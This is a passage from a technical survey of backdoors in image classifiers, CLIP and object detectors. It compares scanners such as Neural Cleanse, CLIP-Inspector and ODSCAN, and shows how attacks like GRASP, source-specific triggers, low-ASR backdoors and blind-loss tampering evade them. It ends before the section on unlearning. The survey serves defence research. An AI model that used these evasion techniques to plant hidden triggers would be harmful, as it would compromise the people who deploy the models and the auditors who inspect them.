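while no colour value may change by more than 4 levels out of 255. These scores are logits, the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. The difference between them is the logit margin. Raising only the target's score can help a rival as well. If a change raises the target's score from 0.30 to 0.35 and a rival's from 0.28 to 0.36, the target has gained but the rival now wins. The margin has fallen from 0.02 to −0.01, so this objective rejects the change. For one attack, changes found with the margin had an average ASR of 91 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the usual loss and 78 per cent for the target's score alone.

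The objective never uses a picture's true class, so the auditor needs no labels. Jindal and colleagues used 1,000 unlabelled pictures that showed none of the candidate classes. This works because the backdoor changes the model's prediction even for pictures unrelated to the customer's task. With only 100 pictures, the ASR of the recovered triggers dropped by 50 to 60 per cent.

CLIP-Inspector then gives each class a suspicion score, which is high if the class's recovered trigger has a high ASR and its search reached a low loss. It flags the model if any class's score is at least two standard deviations above the mean. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly, missing two of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. Its AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel, the search without a mask. It scanned 50 classes in less than an hour,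 while the other two methods took six and eight hours.

The three errors all occurred on datasets whose classes were hard for the model to tell apart. The threshold also calls for some caution, because about two in three clean models would raise a false alarm if the scores of 50 classes followed a normal distribution. The test produced only one false alarm, but it included only ten clean models. With four or fewer candidate classes, no score can be far enough above the mean to reach the threshold, so the rule can never flag a model. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a few known clean and backdoored models where possible.

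CLIP-Inspector does not assume that the trigger is a patch. InverTune, another defence for image–text models, makes that assumption when it identifies the attacker's target class. It optimises an adversarial patch, pastes it onto many pictures, and takes the class that the model predicts most often as the target. It then reconstructs a trigger for that class and repairs the model.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, tested how changing only the structure of the trigger affects InverTune. They planted a backdoor in CLIP with "banana" as the target. When the trigger was a local patch, InverTune identified the target correctly, since the model labelled 76 per cent of the patched pictures "banana". When they replaced the trigger with a faint pattern over the whole picture, InverTune's patch made the model answer "screen" for 73 per cent of the pictures, and hardly ever "banana".

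Working on the wrong class, InverTune reduced the backdoor's ASR only from 93.8 to 72.6 per cent. When the researchers gave it the true target, the ASR fell to 3.5 per cent, with the same accuracy on clean pictures, so almost all of the failure came from the choice of class. InverTune also chose the wrong class for a second backdoor with a trigger over the whole picture, picking "maraca" when the target was "mushroom". Both tests come from researchers who were proposing a competing defence, but supplying the true target isolates the cause of the failure.

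Their other measurements suggest running more than one kind of search. They optimised a faint change to the whole image and, separately, a local patch to move images as far as possible in feature space, without specifying a target class. On the model with the "mushroom" backdoor, the global change raised the target class's probability by 30.6 percentage points and the patch raised it by 0.03. On a model with a patch trigger, the global change raised it by 0.11 points and the patch by 3.43. The patch that exposed this backdoor was four times as large as the planted one and in a different place, so the search needed the right general form but not the exact trigger.

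### More freedom also means more false alarms

Each additional kind of search can raise another false alarm, just as each repeated run can. A single search that allows many kinds of trigger can also raise false alarms. In FeatureRE, the limits on the network F must be tight enough to stop F from repainting every picture as an example of the candidate class, but loose enough to allow the planted trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues varied the limit on how far an altered picture may differ from the original, using 20 models with input-aware backdoors and 20 clean ones. FeatureRE found 18 of the backdoors and raised no false alarms with the strictest limit. It found all 20 with the loosest limit, but also flagged three clean models.

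A freer search also finds ordinary adversarial patterns in clean models, and these cause the same difficulty as natural triggers. In *BEAGLE*'s results for WaNet on CIFAR-10, the more flexible formula raised the average ASR of the recovered triggers from 42 to 94 per cent in backdoored models, but also from 20 to 80 per cent in clean ones. The average gap shrank from 22 to 14 percentage points.

Accuracy nevertheless improved from 58 to 93 per cent, because nearly all backdoored models now had an ASR above the scanner's threshold of 88 per cent, whereas many had a low one before. But that threshold is only 8 points above the average ASR for clean models, so it has to be set much more carefully than the threshold for a search that rarely succeeds on clean models.

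## Backdoors trained to respond only to the exact trigger

An attacker can evade a gradient search even with a small patch as the trigger, which the basic search can represent, by training the model to ignore anything that merely resembles that patch. The gradient then provides little guidance until the search has almost reached the planted trigger.

### Gradient shaping

Zhu and colleagues call their version of this evasion gradient shaping, or GRASP. The attacker adds the mislabelled pictures used in ordinary poisoning, plus a few correctly labelled pictures in which the trigger is slightly distorted. For example, a stop sign with the exact yellow square is labelled "speed limit", while one with a slightly discoloured square is labelled "stop". To keep the loss low on both, the model has to distinguish the exact trigger from distorted versions. Because each distortion is different, the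 set of patterns that activate the backdoor shrinks in many directions.

Suppose a model gives the target class a score of 0.98 for a triggered picture and 0.02 for the clean version, which is 4 units away. The score then changes by an average of 0.24 per unit between them. If the model must also give a score of 0.02 to a near miss only 1 unit from the triggered picture, the average change over that unit is 0.96. Beyond the near miss, the score can stay at about 0.02 and the loss at about 3.9. Instead of sloping toward the trigger from a wide area, the loss surface is then nearly flat except close to the trigger, where it drops steeply.

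Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that GRASP reduces the rate at which the output changes near the trigger. This must be a slip, because their analysis shows that GRASP increases this rate, and the evasion depends on that increase.

An attacker using GRASP only needs to contribute a small part of the training data, whereas many earlier evasions require the attacker to train the model or see its internals. The attacker can also combine GRASP with a trigger designed for another attack.

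### The effect on four searches

Zhu and colleagues added GRASP to seven existing attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They used four network architectures and scanned the models with Neural Cleanse, TABOR, K-Arm and Pixel, taking a small recovered trigger as the sign of a backdoor. The table shows the AUCs without and with GRASP for the VGG-16 architecture on CIFAR-10. LSBA trains the backdoor with softened labels, DEFEAT uses a trigger too faint to notice, and Adaptive-Blend makes triggered pictures resemble the target class in feature space.

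| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | K-Arm | Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.799 → 0.547 | 0.840 → 0.561 | 0.853 → 0.601 | 0.918 → 0.802 |
| LSBA | 0.665 → 0.551 | 0.682 → 0.558 | 0.721 → 0.588 | 0.810 → 0.637 |
| DEFEAT | 0.652 → 0.588 | 0.632 → 0.599 | 0.778 → 0.716 | 0.696 → 0.614 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.671 → 0.542 | 0.665 → 0.563 | 0.682 → 0.572 | 0.769 → 0.628 |
| Average of all seven | 0.705 → 0.550 | 0.699 → 0.566 | 0.756 → 0.629 | 0.817 → 0.697 |

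When GRASP was added to BadNets, Neural Cleanse went from ranking four in five pairs of models correctly to doing little better than guessing. With this architecture, GRASP lowered the AUC in all 84 combinations of attack, dataset and search.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact figures. For each combination of dataset and architecture, Zhu and colleagues describe training two clean models and two backdoored models per attack. Two models of each kind form only four clean-backdoored pairs, so without ties the AUC could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A value like 0.799 must come from repeated runs or from more models than they describe. The AUCs are also surprisingly similar across the four architectures. Neural Cleanse's AUC for BadNets on CIFAR-10 is 0.798 or 0.799 on all four, although even an AUC based on 24 models of each kind would have a standard error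 of about 0.065.

The recovered patches help explain the failure. In ordinary BadNets models on CIFAR-10, the area shared by the Neural Cleanse patch and the planted trigger was 54 per cent of the area they covered together. In GRASP models, the two did not overlap at all. Zhu and colleagues also pasted the recovered patches onto pictures and gave them to a clean model. Patches from ordinary BadNets models almost never worked, but those from GRASP models had an ASR of 88.8 per cent. In the GRASP models, the search had missed the planted trigger and found a natural one, which it could also have found in a clean model.

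### Why Pixel did better

Pixel's AUC for BadNets fell by only 0.12, while those of the other three searches fell by at least 0.25. Averaged over all seven attacks, the falls were much closer, between 0.12 and 0.16, but the weaker searches had less room to fall because an AUC is unlikely to drop much below 0.5, the level of guessing. Pixel kept 62 per cent of its average lead over that level, K-Arm 50 per cent and Neural Cleanse 24 per cent. K-Arm did better than Pixel on DEFEAT, both with and without GRASP.

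Zhu and colleagues do not explain Pixel's advantage. One likely reason is that Pixel has no mask, so it avoids the stalling caused by multiplying mask and pattern in the basic search. Cheng, Shen and colleagues, whose scanner for object detectors is discussed below, describe Pixel's loss surface as smoother. A search that stalls less often has more chances to find a narrow pit in the loss.

The patches that Pixel recovered from BadNets models trained with GRASP had an ASR of only 12.2 per cent on a clean model, so most of them were not general natural triggers. Their overlap with the planted trigger was also only 5 per cent. Pixel may have found other patterns that activate the backdoor, or weaknesses specific to each model. In either case, its higher AUC is useful for detection but does not prove that it recovered the attacker's trigger.

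### Why smaller steps did not help

Using smaller steps, which are less likely to jump across a narrow pit, did little to help Neural Cleanse detect BadNets models with GRASP. Zhu and colleagues tested this with three optimisers: plain gradient descent, Adam, and a method that also uses the curvature of the loss. Even with a step size a tenth of the lowest value normally used, the AUC was only about 0.55. Gradually reducing the step size during the search also made little difference.

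Small steps help only once the search has reached the edge of the region around the trigger where the loss drops. Outside that region the loss is flat, so the gradient does not point towards the trigger, and smaller steps only slow the search down. Using curvature does not help there either, because a flat surface has no curvature.

More random starts would address the actual difficulty, and Zhu and colleagues note that a small effective radius makes them necessary. Their experiments vary the optimiser and step size but not the number of starts, so it is unknown how much computation it would take to find a GRASP trigger this way.

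### What a narrow trigger costs the attacker

A trigger that tolerates little change is easier to disrupt. If it tolerates less than ordinary classification does, the model's recipient can add enough noise to every input to disable the trigger without changing the labels of clean pictures. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far an attacker can reduce the trigger's tolerance, but found that an attacker can easily stay within the limit. Ordinary BadNets triggers tolerate much more change than ordinary classification does, so GRASP can reduce their tolerance considerably and still leave it above that of the ordinary task.

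They also tested RAB, a defence that adds noise to the training data to cancel a trigger's effect. On CIFAR-10, one attack still had an ASR of 95.3 per cent after RAB without GRASP, and 94.6 per cent with it. Because RAB barely affected this attack even without GRASP, the test could hardly have shown whether GRASP helps or hinders an attack against RAB.

Comparing the two radii may also make the attack look more robust to random noise than it is. If the decision boundary is flat, random noise does far less harm than the radius suggests. But GRASP trains the model to ignore triggers altered slightly in many directions, so the boundary may surround the trigger, and much less random noise would then be enough to cross it. A GRASP trigger could therefore fail under noise that clean pictures survive, even if its radius is somewhat larger than theirs.

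A narrow trigger should also work less reliably through a camera, because a printed sticker's colour changes with the light and the printer, and its shape changes with the viewing angle. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DETOUR* that real triggers appear at different sizes and places in the picture, and that minimal changes are hard to capture with a camera. The Post-it on the stop sign worked in a photograph because the model responded to an imperfect version of its training trigger, and GRASP removes that tolerance.

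The available measurements do not show the expected weakness. Zhu and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model with BadNets and one with BadNets and GRASP, then altered the triggered pictures in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The table shows the ASR for three of these alterations.

| Alteration | Severity | BadNets | BadNets with GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mildest | 91.2% | 90.0% |
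| Brightness | Strongest | 74.6% | 69.2% |
| JPEG compression | Mildest | 71.4% | 69.4% |
| JPEG compression | Strongest | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| Contrast | Mildest | 70.0% | 76.6% |
| Contrast | Middle | 16.8% | 33.2% |
| Contrast | Strongest | 6.9% | 13.6% |

The GRASP trigger did about as well as the ordinary one under most of the 15 alterations, and better under changes in contrast. The model may have learned to reject the random distortions used in training while still accepting a uniform change in brightness, which affects all the trigger's pixels together.

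This is weak evidence that such a trigger would work outdoors. With only one model of each kind, a difference of a few points may be due to variation between training runs. At the strongest contrast setting, both figures are close to the 10 per cent that random labels would give. The tests also used altered digital files, without moving or tilting the trigger or showing it from further away.

### Methods that do not search for the trigger

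A scanner that doesn't search for the trigger should be less affected by a backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger. Zhu and colleagues tested this with ten clean and ten backdoored VGG-16 models per dataset. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, GRASP lowered the AUC of MNTD, a classifier trained on other models, from 0.765 to 0.714. It lowered the AUC of Trojan Signature, which looks for traces of a backdoor in the weights, from 0.763 to 0.725. Both scanners detected the GRASP backdoors better than Neural Cleanse, TABOR or K-Arm did, but not as well as Pixel.

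ABS's score fell from 0.844 to 0.651. Zhu and colleagues classify ABS as weight analysis, but it ends with a gradient search for a patch, so a narrow trigger can defeat it in the same way.

GRASP leaves nearly identical pictures with different labels in the training data, so someone with access to that data could look for them. Zhu and colleagues object that comparing all the pictures would take a lot of computation, and that an attacker could also vary the rest of the picture. A recipient who has only the finished model cannot make this check.

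### Exact triggers in object detectors

Few published studies test later defences against GRASP. The closest work is on object detectors, which mark each object in a picture with a box and a class. In *ODSCAN*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) did not test GRASP, but they faced the same difficulty in TrojAI's thirteenth round, where many models responded only to a precise trigger. They call this trigger specificity.

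One of those models contains a backdoor that makes it detect a grey triangle as an object. Cheng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the triangle's position, its size and the target class, but the search still returned a patch that looked little like the triangle and had a very low attack success rate. Their own scanner, ODSCAN, found a close copy of the triangle that worked on every test picture.

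ODSCAN restricts the search to polygons inside a small square. Four straight lines each cut off one corner of the square. If the corner lies at (0, 0) and the line runs through (a, 0) and (0, b), the mask value at the point (x, y) is

H(bx + ay − ab), with H(v) = ½(tanh(γv) + 1).

H is close to 0 on the corner's side of the line and close to 1 on the other, and γ sets how sharp the edge is. With a = 4, b = 2 and γ = 1, the value at the point (1, 1) is H(−2), or about 0.02, so that point is cut off. The value at (5, 5) is H(22), which is practically 1. ODSCAN multiplies the values for the four lines, so eight numbers define the outline. Because H is smooth, gradient descent can move an entire edge by adjusting one of these numbers.

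ODSCAN still optimises an ordinary mask and pattern inside the polygon. The polygon rules out scattered pixels, which probably matters a great deal when the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger. In a test on 12 backdoored and 12 clean models, ODSCAN found 11 of the backdoors with the polygon and six without it, with one false alarm each time. Removing the polygon lowered its accuracy from 91.7 to 70.8 per cent.

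Object detectors pose other problems for a gradient search. A common design proposes 8,732 boxes and then discards nearly all of them, and gradients cannot pass through the discarding step. ODSCAN therefore works with the boxes before that step. It first pushes all boxes near an object towards the target class, then concentrates on those whose target score has begun to rise. To avoid trying every pair of classes, it pastes random patches on or near objects and keeps the five pairs with the highest target scores, which cuts the average scan from 8,565 to 449 seconds.

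ODSCAN's last step is to decide whether a recovered trigger is natural. Because of trigger specificity, it often recovers only a rough version of the trigger, with an ASR of 50 to 70 per cent, and natural patches can reach similar rates in clean detectors. It therefore flags a model only if the trigger has an ASR of at least 60 per cent and the model assigns the target class with an average confidence of at least 0.8. Without the confidence rule, it found all 12 backdoors in the small test but flagged four clean models instead of one.

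In the main comparison, ODSCAN found 123 of 129 backdoored TrojAI models and wrongly flagged eight of 136 clean ones, an accuracy of 0.94. TABOR and ABS, the best of the older searches that Cheng and colleagues adapted to object detectors, reached about 0.61. Pixel did worst, at 0.56, so its advantage on GRASP does not extend to every exact trigger. The polygon accounts for only part of ODSCAN's lead, because the older searches also lacked its method of handling bounding boxes.

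ODSCAN relies on a good guess about the trigger's size. Cheng and colleagues expected triggers to be between 5 and 10 per cent of the picture's width. They found 11 of 12 backdoors with a search square 6 per cent of the picture's width, five with a square twice as wide, and three with a square a quarter of the picture's width.

In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested ODSCAN on backdoors that affect the whole scene, for instance by making every object disappear. It flagged none of the 216 backdoored models. Cheng and colleagues had reported 95 to 100 per cent accuracy on one of the three attacks, which relabels every object in the picture as the target class.

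Wang, Zhao and colleagues blame ODSCAN's failure on its search for a specific pair of source and target classes and its restriction to single-colour patches. But Cheng and colleagues describe ODSCAN as using a pattern that can vary from pixel to pixel, and they recovered a copy of a traffic sign with it, so the two teams may not have run the same version. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also used other datasets and varied the size and position of the triggers. They kept ODSCAN's published settings, so a badly chosen search square could explain much of the failure.

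Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose DistScan, which counts how often a detector proposes each class on clean pictures and compares the result with how often each class occurred in the training data. It classified 97 per cent of models correctly on average, using the threshold that gave the best accuracy on those same models. DistScan does not reconstruct a trigger, so a narrow trigger should not hinder it directly. However, training a model to reject near misses might also change how far its class counts shift, and the tests did not cover such models.

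## Backdoors with a weak, partial or scattered effect

Neural Cleanse works only if the trigger is small and can be found by following gradients. The trigger must also change the model's prediction for nearly every image, whatever its class, and only a few classes can be targets. An attacker can build a backdoor that lacks either of these last two properties, though this usually makes the backdoor less useful.

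### Triggers that work only on chosen classes

A trigger might make a model classify stop signs as speed limits but have no effect on other signs. Ordinary poisoning does not produce this restriction by itself. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned traffic-sign models with triggered pictures from a single class, but the trigger still caused 55 per cent of pictures from all classes to be classified as the target class. When they pasted it onto random images that belonged to no class, the models chose the target class at least 98.7 per cent of the time. The models had learned to respond to the trigger alone. To restrict the trigger to one source class, the attacker must also train the model to ignore it on other signs. Models trained this way classified 96 to 98 per cent of triggered source-class pictures as the target, but only 5 to 12 per cent of those from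 other classes.

A search for one patch that diverts every class is therefore likely to miss the trigger. Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 1,376 models with source-specific backdoors, 32 for each of the 43 possible target classes. It flagged the true target class in 89 models, or 6.5 per cent. Across all the models, it also flagged 3,096 of the 57,792 non-target classes, or 5.4 per cent, so a flag was of almost no use in identifying the target class.

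A threshold that caught 95 per cent of target classes gave a false-alarm rate of 95.3 per cent with source-specific backdoors, compared with 9.4 per cent with ordinary ones in the same kind of model. ABS did better on CIFAR-10, but its false-alarm rate was still 64 per cent. Tang and colleagues suspect that these backdoors act through several neurons together, whereas ABS relies on one neuron being enough.

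*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) describes the same contrast with other triggers. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors that worked on inputs from every class. But when a backdoor sent a single source class to class 7, Neural Cleanse flagged classes 0, 1 and 2.

A separate search for each pair of source and target classes can still find such a trigger, but it takes much more computation. Wang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the increase in computation for traffic signs from a factor of 43 to about 5. It isn't obvious how this would work, because a search over half of the classes at once still looks for a patch that diverts all of them, and the planted trigger diverts only one. Screening the pairs first, as K-Arm does, is the better-tested way to save time.

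Tang and colleagues also developed SCAn, which does not use trigger inversion. It treats a picture's activations as the sum of a part typical of the class and a part for variations such as lighting or pose. It assumes that these variations follow the same distribution in every class. If the target class contains triggered pictures, its activations look like a mixture of two groups. SCAn detected 95 per cent of the target classes in traffic-sign models with source-specific backdoors, with a false-alarm rate of 0.15 per cent.

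But SCAn needs triggered images to examine. A recipient without the training data could run it only on the inputs the model receives in use. Tang and colleagues estimate that about 50 triggered inputs must arrive before SCAn reliably detects further ones.

### Several triggers and several target classes

Planting several triggers for one class does little to hide that class. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers in a traffic-sign model, each a white square in a different position, and each had an attack success rate above 90 per cent. One run of the search found only one of them. That is enough to flag the model, but a recipient who removes only that trigger still has a backdoored model.

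Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search and the repair, and after three rounds all nine triggers had an attack success rate below 5 per cent. Three rounds may have been enough because the triggers were all squares of the same colour. Triggers that look less alike could take longer.

Infecting many classes, each with its own trigger, is more effective because it distorts the comparison between classes. Suppose six of ten classes are infected and the search returns masks of size 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 18, 78, 80, 85 and 90. The median is 17.5, which is within the range of the infected classes. The median distance from it is 3, so the scaled deviation is 4.4 and the smallest mask has an anomaly index of only 0.8. The four clean classes have indices between 13.6 and 16.3, but they are not flagged because the test only flags masks smaller than the median.

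In practice the test fails well before half of the classes are infected. Wang and colleagues could detect up to 3 infected classes out of 10 for handwritten digits, 8 out of 43 for traffic signs, 24 out of 65 for the PubFig faces and 375 out of 1,283 for YouTube Face. Each additional infected class lowers the median and widens the measured spread. If mask sizes for uninfected classes are normally distributed, a class that would have an index of 3 if it were the only one infected has an index of about 2.0, the threshold, when 8 of 43 classes are infected.

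In these models, the search still recovered a trigger for every infected class. These triggers resembled the planted ones and were all smaller than the patches for clean classes. An operator who looked at the ten mask sizes in the example, instead of relying on the index, would see two groups. Several unusually large masks are therefore a reason to look more closely.

If every class is infected, there are no clean classes left to compare against. The operator can then compare the masks with those from a clean model for the same task, or judge each class separately, as the expected-transferability test does. Wang and colleagues also mention the cautious option of repairing every class without deciding which ones are infected. In a traffic-sign model with all 43 classes infected, this reduced the average ASR to 2.8 per cent.

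How much accuracy or attack success rate (ASR) is lost by adding so many backdoors depends on the task. Most of Wang and colleagues' models could hold a trigger for every class without losing accuracy. But in YouTube Face, the average ASR dropped noticeably once more than 15.6 per cent of the classes had a trigger. When Tang and colleagues targeted more than half of the classes in an ImageNet model, its accuracy fell from 76.3 to 71.1 per cent and the ASR from 99.3 to 58.4 per cent.

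### Triggers that seldom work

The attacker can also weaken the trigger. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) consider a supplier who plants an ordinary backdoor and then trains the model further until the trigger works on only a small share of pictures. The supplier delivers this model and keeps a copy. The recipient inspects the model with standard methods, without knowing the trigger or the target class.

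The shortcut inequality does not apply here, because it assumes that the trigger moves every input into the target class. If a trigger diverts only one picture in ten, its size sets no upper limit on the patch needed to divert nearly all of them. The operator could let the search accept patches that divert only 10 per cent of the pictures, but ordinary classes would then need much smaller patches too, since some pictures lie close to a decision boundary in any classifier.

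Riaz and Yu tested four defences on models for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. All four detected the ordinary backdoors and classified the weakened ones as clean:

- With Neural Cleanse, the target class had by far the smallest mask before the weakening. Afterwards its mask was about as large as the others, and the mask sizes looked like those of a clean model.
- STRIP could no longer separate triggered from clean inputs, because the model's answer to a triggered picture now changed when STRIP blended in other images.
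- FreeEagle, which looks for unusual links between classes in the model's internal features, gave a CIFAR-10 model an anomaly score of 2.5 before the weakening and 0.2 afterwards. Its threshold is 1.
- DeBackdoor searches for the trigger with the highest ASR, using a smoothed version of the rate as its score.

The table gives DeBackdoor's scores.

| Data | Clean model | Ordinary backdoor | Weakened backdoor |
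|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Traffic signs | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The weakened models score slightly higher than the clean ones, but the scores for individual classes make it doubtful that a lower threshold would solve the problem. In one CIFAR-10 model with a white patch as the trigger, the true target class scored 0.15, the lowest of all ten classes, while another class scored 0.40. With a blended trigger on traffic signs, the target class had the highest score, at 0.50, but a class without a backdoor reached 0.43.

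### What a weak backdoor is still worth

Riaz and Yu assume an attacker who tests triggered pictures on the retained copy of the network and submits only one that works. If the trigger works on 5 per cent of pictures, testing 45 unrelated pictures gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. This suits an attacker who can upload any file, but not one who needs a particular picture misclassified. A trigger that usually fails would also be of little use on a road sign, where the attacker cannot control the picture that a car's camera takes.

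Anyone with a copy of the model can also compute an adversarial example, which requires no backdoor. Riaz and Yu therefore measured how many optimisation steps it took to push a picture into the target class. Clean pictures on a clean model needed about 30 steps on average, and triggered pictures on a weakened model needed about two. This comparison changes both the picture and the model, so it doesn't isolate the backdoor's effect. Even 30 steps take an attacker very little computation.

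A stronger argument for the backdoor is that its effect may survive filtering. Reducing the colour depth and blurring the picture undid 80 per cent of the adversarial examples but almost none of the backdoor's successes. In the experiments with STRIP, however, the weakened trigger quickly lost its effect as the disturbance grew. The backdoor's robustness may therefore depend on how the recipient alters the input.

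Reese and colleagues point out that a low success rate can also be enough for an attacker if the model encounters the trigger many times or has many users. They tested TrojAI's detectors on models that the programme had left out of its official tests because their triggers worked too poorly. In one group of models, which answered questions about a text, the score for producing the attacker's answer was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the official tests required more than 0.75. The researchers ran every detector submitted up to March 2024, and the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

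The best detectors from four teams all achieved a perfect AUC on the official models, but their results varied widely on 12 large language models in which every trigger had an attack success rate below 95 per cent. The worst detector did little better than chance on those 12. Twelve models are too few for precise figures, and a trigger with a success rate below 95 per cent can still work most of the time.

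These results are also more about detection in general than about trigger inversion. Of the methods with a perfect AUC in that round, one measures how strongly a model has memorised particular sequences of text, and another reconstructs the attacker's target text instead of the trigger.

The two studies' results may differ because their backdoors became weak in different ways. TrojAI's question-answering models never properly learned the backdoor during training. Riaz and Yu planted a strong backdoor and then trained against its trigger, which may remove more of the evidence. They also judged the defences by whether a model's score crossed a threshold, while AUC depends only on how the scores rank the models. A scanner can keep a high AUC even if all its scores for backdoored models drop below that threshold.

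A low ASR does not always prevent recovery of the trigger either. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition that used an ImageNet model with 16 planted triggers, some of them everyday objects. One entry, FEUD, ran a gradient search for a patch and then refined the result with an image generator. The fork trigger had an ASR of 31 per cent, but 85 per cent of survey participants picked "fork" from eight options when they saw the recovered version. The figure was 88 per cent for a sandwich (ASR 37 per cent) but 3 per cent for an apple (ASR 39 per cent). The competitors knew these triggers beforehand, so their success does not show that a scanner would have flagged the model.

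### Backdoors that leave little trace in the model

An attacker who controls training can keep a strong trigger and train the model to pass a particular inspection. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes an early example, in which the attacker tampers with the code that computes the training loss but never sees the data or the finished model. The tampered code also trains the model to resist the patches that a search like Neural Cleanse finds.

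In an ImageNet model, the resulting backdoor worked on 99.94 per cent of triggered pictures and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9 points. Neural Cleanse returned a larger mask than it did for a clean model. The planted trigger was itself a small solution, but the search failed to find it, as also happens with gradient shaping. The experiment tested only Neural Cleanse, as a stand-in for all such searches, so a different search or many more random starts might have found the trigger.

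A second version evaded SentiNet, which looks for the image region the model's answer depends on. The attack kept this region similar with and without the trigger, which lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the same approach easily defeats defences that compare activations.

The paper proposes two defenses. The first is certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no input change below a certain size alters the model's answer. This rules out triggers below that size, but not triggers that are large by the chosen measure, such as physical objects. The second defense checks at every training step that the sequence of computations matches a signed reference, since the tampered loss requires extra computations. This protects people who train a model with somebody else's code, but not those who receive only the finished weights.

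In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of backdoors in model weights. They tested twelve earlier attacks, many of them designed to have invisible triggers or inconspicuous activations, against nine methods that repair a model by pruning neurons or retraining it. On CIFAR-10, every attack failed against at least one of these methods. The researchers attribute this to a small number of neurons in each backdoored model whose output changes sharply when the trigger appears. Removing those neurons disables the backdoor and largely preserves accuracy on ordinary inputs.

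Grond, Xu, Liu and colleagues' own attack, spreads the backdoor over many neurons by repeatedly suppressing the conspicuous ones during training. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. They trained 60 Grond models on CIFAR-10 and ran five inversion-based scanners on them. BTI-DBF flagged 11 of the models, Neural Cleanse 8 and TABOR 7, while FeatureRE and UNICORN detected none. UNICORN failed because it tended to report every class as a target, even in clean models.

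Neural Cleanse's 8 detections (13 per cent of the models) may not mean much either, because in Yang and colleagues' experiments it raised a false alarm in 28 per cent of runs on clean CIFAR-10 models.

It is less clear whether spreading the backdoor over many neurons caused these failures. Neural Cleanse and TABOR look for patches, so they are poorly suited to finding a faint pattern over the whole picture. Grond's trigger also uses features of the target class, which makes it harder to distinguish from a natural trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained models with and without the spreading to isolate its effect, but they compared these models using repair methods, not the five scanners. The evidence that spreading protects a backdoor from repair is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it hides the backdoor from inversion.

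Repair without a recovered trigger is still useful against the older attacks. FT-SAM, a form of retraining that shrinks unusually large weights, reduced the ASR of all twelve older attacks to below 24 per cent on CIFAR-10. It was less reliable on a 200-class selection from ImageNet, where three of the eight attacks tested still had an ASR of at least 76 per cent. Grond's ASR on CIFAR-10 remained between 77 and 80 per cent after FT-SAM.

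A defender with access to the training data can instead use a method called CT, which trains a model on the suspect data together with randomly labelled clean pictures. The random labels disrupt what the model learns about ordinary classes but leave the link between trigger and target intact, so CT flags pictures for which the model still predicts the label given in the suspect data. When 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, CT found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 671 clean ones. When 2.5 per cent was poisoned, it found only 115 of 1,250 and wrongly flagged 7,220. Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to Grond's use of the target class's ordinary features, which the random labels also disrupt.

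## How to repair a model with the recovered trigger

A recipient who finds a backdoor can reject the model or try to make it safe. Wang and colleagues use the recovered trigger to filter out inputs that activate the same neurons as the trigger does, to prune those neurons, or to retrain the model to ignore the trigger, which they call unlearning. The filter is meant to protect the model until its owner repairs it.

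### Filtering and pruning

To build the filter, Wang and colleagues run pictures with and without the recovered trigger through the model and select the 1 per cent of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activations differ most. In the traffic-sign model, these neurons had an average activation of 43 on clean pictures, 270 on pictures with the recovered trigger and 304 on pictures with the planted one. The filter rejects any input that raises this average above a threshold, which the operator sets using clean pictures.

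When its threshold was set to reject 5 per cent of clean pictures, the filter missed fewer than 1.63 per cent of triggered pictures in the four models backdoored by data poisoning. In the two Trojan Attack models, where the recovered and planted triggers activate largely different neurons, it missed 4.3 and 28.5 per cent. If triggers are rare, this threshold also produces far more false alarms than detections. For example, if one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, the filter rejects about 500 clean inputs for every triggered input it catches.

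Pruning uses the same ranking. The operator sets neuron outputs to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, until the recovered trigger stops working. In the traffic-sign model, this required pruning about 30 per cent of the layer's neurons. The top 1 per cent are enough to activate the backdoor, but networks are highly redundant, so lower-ranked neurons can still activate it after those are pruned. The planted trigger's ASR fell to nearly zero, and accuracy fell by 5.06 points.

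The effect of pruning on accuracy depends on which layer is pruned. In the YouTube Face model, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, many of which also help to recognise ordinary faces. Pruning that layer until the ASR fell to 1.6 per cent reduced accuracy from 97.55 to 81.4 per cent. Pruning the last convolutional layer, which detects local patterns in the picture, worked better, bringing the ASR below 1 per cent in all four poisoned models and lowering accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points.

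The rule for when to stop pruning can mislead an operator who has only the recovered trigger. In the Trojan Square model, pruning 30 per cent of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's ASR to 10.1 per cent, so the repair would have seemed nearly complete, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3 per cent of pictures.

### Unlearning

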